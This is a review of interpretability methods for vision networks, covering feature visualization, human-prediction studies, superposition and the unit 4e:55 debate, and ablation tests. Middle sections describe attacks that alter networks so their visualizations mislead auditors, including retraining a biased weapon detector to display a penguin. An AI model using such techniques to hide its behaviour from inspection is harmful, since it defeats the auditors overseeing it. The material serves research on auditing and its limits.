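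Montavon and colleagues conclude that the right strength for the preference depends on the purpose. When checking a network for faults, a weak preference, such as one for natural colours, can be enough, and the main danger is an image model that fits its training images too closely. When learning about a concept that the network already predicts correctly, it is more important that the preference not be too weak.

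### A practical recipe and a simpler alternative

The method in *Feature Visualization* uses no learned image model. Olah and colleagues developed it on GoogLeNet (Inception V1), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Much of the noise in images generated without constraints consists of very fine patterns. Layers that skip positions or shrink the feature maps appear to contribute to this noise by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

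The first remedy changes how the algorithm represents the image. Instead of adjusting individual pixels, the algorithm adjusts the strengths of waves of different widths (a Fourier representation) and rescales the waves so that fine ones do not dominate. It also recombines the colour channels to remove the correlations between them. The second remedy is to transform the image slightly before every step. The algorithm shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This removes patterns that activate the unit only at one exact position and size. The full procedure takes 2,560 steps.

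A single picture may show only one of several things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore computed sets of pictures, adding to the objective a term that rewards differences between them. For one unit, the single picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Photographs, including one of a spoon with similar colour and texture, supported this reading. The extra term can introduce irrelevant details, because the pictures have to differ in some way.

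A simpler method is to show people the photographs that activate the unit most, as the labelling studies did with their raters. These images are always realistic, and adding photographs with medium or low activations shows more of the unit's behaviour. But things in photographs occur together, so if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also show dogs' faces. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization can separate the features that cause the activation from those that merely accompany them. If so, people who see synthetic pictures should predict a unit's behaviour better than people who see photographs.

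### Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its pictures?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could tell which of two new photographs strongly activated a unit, using units throughout Inception V1. As a guide, participants saw reference images that activated the unit very strongly or very weakly. These were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet.

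In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph.

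Synthetic pictures evidently carry information about units. But the task favours photographs, because participants can look for a resemblance between the references and the correct answer, which is also a photograph. The task also does not directly test the claim about causes, since a dog's face is a good clue to the right answer even if the unit responds only to its eyes.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which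 the eyes are visible.

The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five conditions. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Choosing the copy that hid less of the main object, without any references, gave 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. The reference images helped a little, but the synthetic ones had no clear advantage at the task they were supposed to be better for. However, fixed-size squares are a crude intervention because they may cover only part of the decisive feature or hide other things with it.

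*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger and newer networks have units that are easier to understand, again using the task of choosing between two photographs. It covered 767 units in nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

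With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet. Reference photographs helped more than synthetic images wherever the researchers compared them. The 80% figure came from an easy version of the task, in which participants chose between photographs with the most extreme activations. When the researchers tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Participants had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but they learned much less about its ordinary activity.

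*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the comparison between networks. The study repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, although the replacements should have been nearly useless. They could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but measured as gains over the new baselines, ViT-B/32's result is three or four points higher than ResNet-50's.

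This weakens rankings of networks based on small differences in raw accuracy. It matters less for Borowski and colleagues' comparison, which used the same network for both kinds of picture. Participants also did better with photographs in the condition that showed a single strongly activating image, with no weakly activating references to use for elimination.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two other tasks. Participants studied a synthetic picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the activation occurred. They then either clicked where they expected the activation in a new photograph, or described what the pictures had in common. The study covered six vision transformers and 13,400 responses from 377 people. The researchers tested features found by sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of many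 features, with only a few active at once.

On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect click, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, although it had the lowest click score, so feeling that one understands a set of images is a poor substitute for testing it.

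Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running such tests on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Automatic measures are not yet a reliable replacement. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures for sparse-autoencoder features with a score validated in its own user study. The common measures did not correlate with that score or with one another.

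### Pictures that have nothing to do with photographs

An image generated for a unit need not reflect how the unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network in which it does not.

Their method uses the fact that synthetic pictures look different from photographs at every stage of the optimization. They trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A new unit A can combine them as follows, where k is a very large number:

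- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. The unit responds to feathers as before. During activation maximization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The gradient then leads to a picture of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, giving each one the picture of another. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and the drop occurred because the classifier occasionally mistook one kind of image for the other. They could also make the pictures show the *Mona Lisa* by replacing D with a filter that contained a fixed pattern.

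A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on synthetic pictures usually producing much higher activations than any photograph. It adds units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. In a layer of ResNet-50, this made the synthetic pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Researchers mostly study networks that nobody has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception V1. They generated an image for each class, ran it through the network, and compared its activations at every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the usual value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

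The similarity was about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and increased only in the last third. In the layers where it was about 0, the activations for a synthetic picture of a cat were no closer to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza were. The mismatch extended to layers that respond to parts of objects, so the synthetic picture reaches a high class score largely through different intermediate activations from a photograph's. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a picture can show a cat without having a photograph's fine texture. The test covered class pictures from one method in one network, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it as a check for new methods.

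They also proved a limit on how well a unit's activations can be predicted from its extremes. Suppose someone knows exactly which image gives a unit its highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what both values are. For any other image, guessing halfway between the two values gives an error of at most half the range. No method of prediction from this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if one knows that the function is a neural network.

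Knowing which inputs give a unit's lowest and highest outputs is not enough to tell which of the two its output for another input is closer to. For example, imagine two units with a single input, brightness x from 0 to 1. The first outputs 0 until x is almost 1 and then rises to 1. The second rises to 1 just above x = 0 and stays there. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

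The theorem concerns guarantees in the worst case. It means a picture alone cannot rule out that a unit behaves quite differently on other images. Pictures of real units can still be informative, as they were for the participants who scored above chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with natural examples.

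### Changing a unit's picture by retraining

An inspector could find the added circuits by examining the network's architecture. Later attacks leave the architecture alone and change only the weights. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrained networks with two aims: to keep the activations on real images the same, and to change the unit's response to the images that activation maximization passes through on its way from noise. In that region, the unit's activation becomes approximately

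C − (γ/2)‖t − q‖²,

where q is the current image, t is the picture that the attacker wants, and C and γ are constants. The gradient of this expression is γ(t − q), which points straight at the attacker's picture from anywhere in the region.

In ResNet-50, the attack made the generated image for the "wolf spider" output show the fur and eyes of a Dalmatian, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Another test used a weapon detector built to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the image for the relevant feature clearly showed a rifle, which would have helped an auditor find the fault. After the attack, it showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other things just as well.

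Looking at the photographs that activate a unit most is a good defence against this attack, because the retraining is designed to preserve responses to photographs. For the rifle feature, the top 100 photographs before and after retraining had an overlap of 0.84, measured like IoU, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider feature, the overlap was 0.56. A photograph of a Dalmatian now activated that feature most, but the top 100 contained no other Dalmatians.

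Comparing generated images with the photographs that most activate a unit makes deception harder, but this defence fails if the attacker targets the photographs too. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that retraining can also change which images from a data set activate a unit most. An auditor who receives a network from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour therefore cannot fully rely on either kind of image.

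### Newer ways of making pictures

Plain activation maximization is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to sparse-autoencoder features, with penalties for large pixel values and for differences between neighbouring pixels. MACO, another current method, fixes the amplitude of each spatial frequency at a level typical of natural images and optimizes only the phase. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the units that contributed to a decision.

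*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until the distributions of its activations in several layers match those of a set of real images, rather than maximising a unit's activation. The real images come either from a class or from the patches that activate a unit most. Matching the distributions discourages repetition, because a picture that repeats the same eye fifty times would produce far too many high values in some units. For hidden units, the method also gives more weight to the activations that contribute to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not end up in a picture of its beak.

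Görgün and colleagues generated images of ResNet-50's classes and checked how often ResNet-50 and, separately, CLIP recognised the intended class. Their test included DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of real images.

| Images | ResNet-50 correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe based on *Feature Visualization* | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
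| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% |

In a study with 58 participants, people also gave VITAL's pictures higher ratings and described their classes more accurately. The pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but part of the improvement comes from the reference images, which already show the class or the patches that activate the unit. The comparisons are mostly between synthetic methods, so they do not overturn the finding that natural examples are more useful for predicting a unit's activation. VITAL addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured by matching activations in intermediate layers, but it matches how often each value occurs, not where in the map. This may be one reason it has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

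Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the search for a single best image with random sampling. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and s(x) is the activation of a feature, they draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(βs(x)).

With β = 0, the samples are ordinary images, and as β increases, strongly activating images become more common. Suppose there are only two kinds of image, one with probability 0.9 and activation 0, and the other with probability 0.1 and activation 2. With β = 1, the second kind makes up 45% of the samples instead of 10%. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, the distribution of the samples is as close as possible to that of natural images. Selecting photographs above a cut-off does not guarantee this, and a small change in the cut-off can replace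 many of the examples.

The logarithm of the formula is log p(x) + βs(x) plus a constant, which has the same form as Montavon and colleagues' objective with an image model. Their method searches for the image that maximizes this function, while sampling also shows the variety of images around that maximum. Zhou and colleagues drew the samples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tested the method on features of DINOv3. The generator again serves as the model of natural images, so some details in the pictures may come from it rather than from the network under study.

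## Whether one unit carries one concept

Describing one unit at a time, with a label or a generated picture, is a sensible way to study a network only if single units are meaningful parts of it. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that they are. They found that the images that activated a single unit most usually had something in common. They then gave every unit in the layer a random weight and added up the weighted activations, and the images with the highest totals also had something in common. They concluded that individual units in the higher layers are no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

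If that is right, the label "snow" gives little information about a unit, because almost any mixture of units would have received some label. Bau and colleagues tested the claim in their 2017 paper by counting the concepts Network Dissection could match before and after they mixed a layer's units.

### Rotating a layer

A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers at each position in an image, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. A weighted sum of the units corresponds to a direction in this space, and a single unit corresponds to a direction along one axis. Rotating the layer means replacing the axes with new ones that are still at right angles to each other.

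Two units are enough to show the effect. Suppose unit 1 responds to snow and unit 2 to firs, so that a snowy position gives the values (5, 0) and a position on a fir gives (0, 5). Turning the axes by 45 degrees produces two new units:

A = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and B = (u₂ − u₁)/√2.

Snow now gives about (3.5, −3.5) and firs give about (3.5, 3.5). Unit A responds equally to both, so it is a poor detector of either. But no information is lost, because the old value of unit 1 is (A − B)/√2 and that of unit 2 is (A + B)/√2.

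Bau and colleagues did the same to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes, using a rotation Q drawn uniformly at random. The squared weights in each new unit add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and a new unit is usually a blend of many old ones.

The rotation need not affect accuracy. Suppose the layer's original output for an image x is f(x) and the rest of the network is g, so the class scores are g(f(x)). The rotation Q changes the layer's output to Qf(x). If the network then applies the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, before g, the scores are g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)) for every image. The two networks give the same scores and differ only in what their units respond to.

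Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts among the rotated units than among the original ones. Bau and colleagues also tried rotating the axes only part of the way towards Q, and the number of concepts fell as the rotation got larger. If most directions in the space corresponded to some concept, the rotation would have swapped one set of concepts for another and left the total about the same.

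This is strong evidence against the 2013 claim, at least for this layer. The earlier comparison relied on people looking at a handful of top images, and people easily find a common theme in so few. A high IoU over the whole collection is harder to achieve. The experiment also shows that a network can be accurate without readable units, since the rotated network is exactly as accurate as the original.

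ReLU is one likely reason the original axes are special. It acts on each unit separately, so the network's calculation treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. Without such a step, concepts would be less likely to align with those axes.

The result still falls well short of showing that each unit carries one concept. Bau and colleagues compared units with random directions, but a carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit does. Some rotated units may also respond to things that Broden does not label. And when a unit passed the cut-off for several concepts, the count used only the best match, so a unit that responded to both dogs and cupcakes would have counted as a dog detector if dogs were the better match.

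### The unit for cats and cars

The best-known unit of this mixed kind is 4e:55, unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper proposed a programme for reverse-engineering networks. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, its central claims were that networks consist of features, that features correspond to directions, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features form in different networks. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such units are a problem for the programme. A high value from 4e:55 could mean a cat or a car, so a diagram of the network that labels the unit "cat" would be wrong whenever the unit was responding to a car.

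The leading explanation for polysemantic units became superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units and using each unit for several concepts. Suppose a layer has four units and the task calls for six concepts. Four units form six different pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. A cat might switch on units 1 and 2, a car units 1 and 3, and a loaf of bread units 3 and 4. A unit in the next layer can then detect cats by computing

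max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1).

For a cat, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For a car, only one of the two units is on, so the result is 0. Unit 1 is in three of the six pairs. The images that activate it most strongly would therefore show three kinds of thing with no obvious connection.

The scheme fails when concepts appear together. A cat next to a loaf of bread switches on all four units, so the detectors for all six concepts respond, four of them wrongly. The explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a more compact version in which two units represent five concepts by their exact levels of activity, but a dog and a heart together can look like an apple. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, such as cat faces and car fronts, which seldom occupy the same spot in a photograph.

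If superposition explains why unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, there is no point in looking for what the two have in common, because the network could have paired cats with teapots and worked about as well. Researchers would have to disentangle the concepts before interpreting them.

*Zoom In* supported this reading with both a unit and a circuit. In the circuit, a car detector appeared to feed into a group of units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the dog units, in a combination that later layers could recognise.

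### A V shape

Nick Cammarata, one of those researchers and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He had seen the grid of images for 4e:55 hundreds of times. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata finally spent a few seconds asking what single thing the images might show and concluded that the unit detects a V shape. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle narrow to a point.

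The new label covers images that "cat or car" does not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train among the things that activate the unit and notes that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave it inactive.

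These extra cases matter more than the cats and cars. A cat's face and a car's front also share left-right symmetry and a pair of round, shiny spots, so those images alone could suggest a detector of eyes and headlights. The nose of a bullet train seen from the side has no such pair, and the inhibition by round shapes is also evidence against this reading. The Dobermann shows that an animal's face is not sufficient to activate the unit.

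But the examples only partly test the label. They show that V shapes are common among the images that activate the unit, which is what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall, but not how many V shapes fail to activate it. A proper test would compare the unit's responses to roof gables, paper planes, open scissors and plain drawn Vs of many sizes and angles with its responses to rounded versions of the same pictures. It would also have to cover the cat legs in the 2020 description.

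Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version makes clear that the unit does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This softens his original denial that it was a cat-and-car unit at all. The two descriptions are compatible, because the V shape is a proposed reason why cats and cars activate the unit and other objects do not.

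He also withdrew his interpretation of the car circuit. He now argues that no later unit uses the combination of dog units to recover the car. This is a serious objection because superposition requires something downstream to separate the concepts again. In the four-unit example, the pairs would be useless without a detector for each pair. The circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

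He proposes recursive generalization instead of superposition. A unit starts with one pattern and, as training continues, extends to related patterns, which may extend further. In his example, a language model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last patterns would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but following it through training would show how each step led to the next.

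The two hypotheses make different predictions about which things share a unit. Under superposition, they should tend to be things that rarely occur together, whether or not they are alike, while under recursive generalization they should tend to be alike in some way that is useful to the network. In a network with fewer units, superposition should mix more unrelated concepts into each one, whereas on Cammarata's account each unit should cover a broader concept.

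Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 that ranged over a factor of 300 in size. He found that a single unit covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large ones have several units for particular kinds. He also modernised the architecture without changing the model's size or training data. Almost no units in the last layer of the original were interpretable, but he judged 99% to 100% of that layer to be easily interpretable in the improved version. When he retrained the original design and followed its least interpretable units, he found that they had spread into neighbouring concepts.

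The retraining results are more informative than the rereading of one unit, because they show that much of the confusion in InceptionV1's late layers came from a fixable design weakness. They are less informative about networks already in use. Someone who has to audit an old network cannot replace it with a cleaner one from the same architecture family, and its units remain hard to read whatever the cause. The percentage also depends on a judgement of what is "easily interpretable", and much of the later argument was about that judgement.

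### How broad can one concept be?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay set too loose a standard for a unit with a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

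Each step in the history of the "iy" neuron is small, but a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning because such a chain connects them, very few neurons will count as having two. The V shape is a better case for Cammarata, since all the examples share one property, which can be seen without any history.

However, inputs that seem unrelated may share a hidden property, which a rater can miss by giving up too early. Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's cases, a neuron in a language model that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters from web addresses, and to some Bengali text. The decoded strings contained words with "pr", as did the translated Bengali, but a rater who hadn't decoded or translated them would have recorded three unrelated meanings.

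Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worried that one may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A unit for pointed objects might do something quite unexpected in combination with another unit, such as one for socks. Head Topics also reports the objection that understanding a network requires knowing how its neurons connect as well as what each responds to. For 4e:55, that would mean finding out whether later layers use it to recognise cats, cars, both or neither.

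Most of the new figures concern language models. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but he warns that the share depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' contributions to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

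The method behind that second figure is also relevant to image classifiers. A neuron can respond to many inputs and still have a single effect. One neuron in Shone and Dunlap's study promoted the name "John" both for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its inputs mix religion with computer security, but its effect is the same in both cases. The measure counts only neurons that contribute "two concepts at once", so it misses a neuron that contributes one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another.

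In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim than the essay's title suggests. They group a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons cause them and which later ones use them. Most neurons had either one such group or one that clearly dominated, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Applying their method to 4e:55 would mean checking whether the same earlier units drive it for cats and for cars. If edge and angle detectors drive it in both cases, "V shape" is a good description. If fur and eye detectors drive it for cats while wheel and headlight detectors drive it for cars, the unit has two functions, even if a person can think of a word that covers both.

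### Reading directions instead of units

A concept may be easier to read from several units together than from any one of them, whether or not superposition is the reason. Suppose a V-shape unit outputs v = 4 for cat faces and car fronts and 0 for a fur rug, while a fur unit outputs f = 3 for cats and the rug and 0 for cars. Neither unit alone separates cats from the other two, but the direction with weights 1 and 2 does. The weighted sum v + 2f is 10 for the cat, 4 for the car and 6 for the rug, so a cut-off at 8 picks out only the cat.

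*Net2Vec*, published by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi in 2018, searches for such directions using the labelled images in Broden. For each concept, it learns a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted combination of their activation maps outlines the concept as closely as possible. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several units, and that one unit often contributed to several concepts. This is consistent with the rotation experiment, because units can match concepts much better than random directions do and still match them less well than directions learned for the purpose.

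Because Net2Vec fits its weights to the concept labels, it can find a direction that represents a concept but that the network itself never uses. A good fit shows that the information is present in the layer and could be extracted with the right weights, but it doesn't show that the next layer extracts it. A single unit's activation is at least a value that the network computes.

Other methods look for combinations of units without starting from a list of concepts. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes collecting hundreds of thousands of examples of units acting together in a vision network and making pictures of the space they jointly represent. The researchers used these pictures to design image edits that fool the network. Some of the most effective edits exploited detectors that the network uses for more than one purpose, and these worked up to 93% of the time. Sharing a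 detector between two kinds of object therefore affects the network's answers, even if we can name what the objects have in common.

Sparse autoencoders, whose features Colin and colleagues tested on people, are now the most common way to find directions without labels. Each one tries to rebuild a layer's activations, a, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. If the directions are d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length 1, and the amounts of each are z₁, z₂ and so on, none of them negative, training minimises

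‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using large amounts of many directions at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The collection usually contains more directions than the layer has units, so in the four-unit example each of the six concepts could have its own direction even though none has its own unit.

The penalty does not guarantee that a direction will match a concept people would choose. Suppose the snow and fir units both have an activation of 5 at one spot in an image of a ski resort. Rebuilding these activations from separate snow and fir directions takes an amount of 5 for each, or 10 in total, while a single direction halfway between the two takes only about 7.1. If snow and firs often occur together in the training images, the autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty by learning one feature for "snow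 with firs", even though the network already had a separate unit for each.

Results from 2025 and 2026 on autoencoder features in vision networks are encouraging but hard to compare with results for units. The click scores in Colin and colleagues' study suggest that the features are readable, but not that they are more readable than the units of the same layer. Chiaburu and colleagues found that automatic measures disagree, so a claim that features are more readable than units may also depend on the choice of measure. Readable features may also reflect patterns already present in the photographs. A useful check is to train the same kind of autoencoder on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

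Work on language models has weakened the case for replacing units altogether. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how different teams got different features from the same model, and how features that had seemed precise proved vague on closer inspection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder only approximates the layer it imitates, so a researcher who gets an equally compact description from the neurons avoids one source of error.

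Some concepts may also not correspond to a straight direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a model that represents the position of a car on a mountain. Moving the activations in a straight line from one position to another garbled the model's output partway, and sometimes the car jumped to a third position. The pose of an object in a photograph might behave similarly, since a head, for example, turns through a continuous range of angles. If so, a single direction would capture a small turn but not a large one.

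### What the observer contributes to a label

Cammarata, quoted by Mowshowitz, writes that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Results on GPT-2 XL, an early language model, give this some support. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023. With newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model has not changed, so the difference comes from the tools and the standard for what counts as a meaning. It is unclear how much each contributes, and Nanda in effect objects that the standard accounts for too much of the difference.

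However, a unit's label does not depend only on the observer's choices. Bau and colleagues rotated the units while keeping the list of concepts and the cut-off fixed, and the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%.

A vocabulary of nouns makes some units look more mixed than they are. Broden has no labels for outlines or poses, so a method that uses it could at best describe 4e:55 as "cat OR car", much as Mu and Andreas's method produced a list of objects for the unit whose images shared vertical rails. Cammarata believes the problem is widespread. By his count, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When a unit puzzles him, he often makes progress by asking how he would describe it without listing nouns.

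For the same reason, it is hard to prove that a unit is "polysemantic". The label means that no common property exists, but researchers can observe only that nobody has found one yet. "One concept" is easier to defend because a sufficiently vague concept will cover any set of images. Tigges and colleagues make the related point that whether a neuron counts as having one meaning depends on what one accepts as a single concept.

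Researchers can use new images to choose between two such descriptions without first agreeing on a definition. If unit 4e:55 responds to cats and cars as such, a cat curled up with its face hidden should activate it to some degree and a folded paper plane should not. If it responds to V shapes, the opposite should happen.

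## Testing what a unit does inside the network

A label does not show whether the network uses the unit, since the unit's output may have no effect on later layers. To test this, researchers ablate the unit by setting its output to zero, then measure how much accuracy on test photographs drops.

### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues ran this test on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. They measured the network's accuracy over all 365 scene classes and its balanced accuracy in distinguishing each class from the rest. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal lowered balanced accuracy the most detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

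| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the damage on other photographs, so units that ranked high by chance could not inflate the result.

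Balanced accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever labels other scenes "ski resort", a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, 64.0% means about 28%, and 53.5% means about 7%. (This conversion is unsafe for the bottom row, because a network that gets 2.1% of all scenes right may well label many of them "ski resort".)

The 20 units also help the network classify other scenes. Each of the 365 classes has the same number of test photographs, so a loss of 0.7 points in overall accuracy means a total loss of 0.7 × 365, or about 256 points, across the classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these. The rest must come from other scenes, presumably ones that also contain snow, mountains, houses or trees.

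Other classes gave similar results. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units even improved accuracy.

They also found that units among the four most important for many classes had the highest IoU with a concept, while units important for one class or none matched concepts less well. A snow detector is useful for ski resorts, igloos and glaciers, whereas a unit that serves one class may combine several cues that have no single name. But IoU also depends on how common a concept is, and common things appear in more kinds of scene, so frequency may explain part of the link between importance and IoU.

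### The dispute over selective units

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They wanted to know whether units that specialise in one class matter more than others. Their measure of specialisation compares a unit's average activation for its best class, μ₁, with its average over all other classes, μ₂:

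selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

A unit active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for all classes scores 0. Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes, four of which are furry animals, and a fur unit has an average activation of 10 for those four and 0 for the rest. Then μ₁ is 10, μ₂ is 30/9 or about 3.3, and the selectivity is 0.5. The unit detects fur perfectly, but its score is middling because fur is not one of the classes.

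Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose across all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, this rise was almost unrelated to the unit's selectivity (correlation 0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more harm than removing others.

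Further experiments supported the same conclusion. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, lost accuracy sooner as units were ablated than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and training data, the five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that methods that study them, including activation maximization, may mislead.

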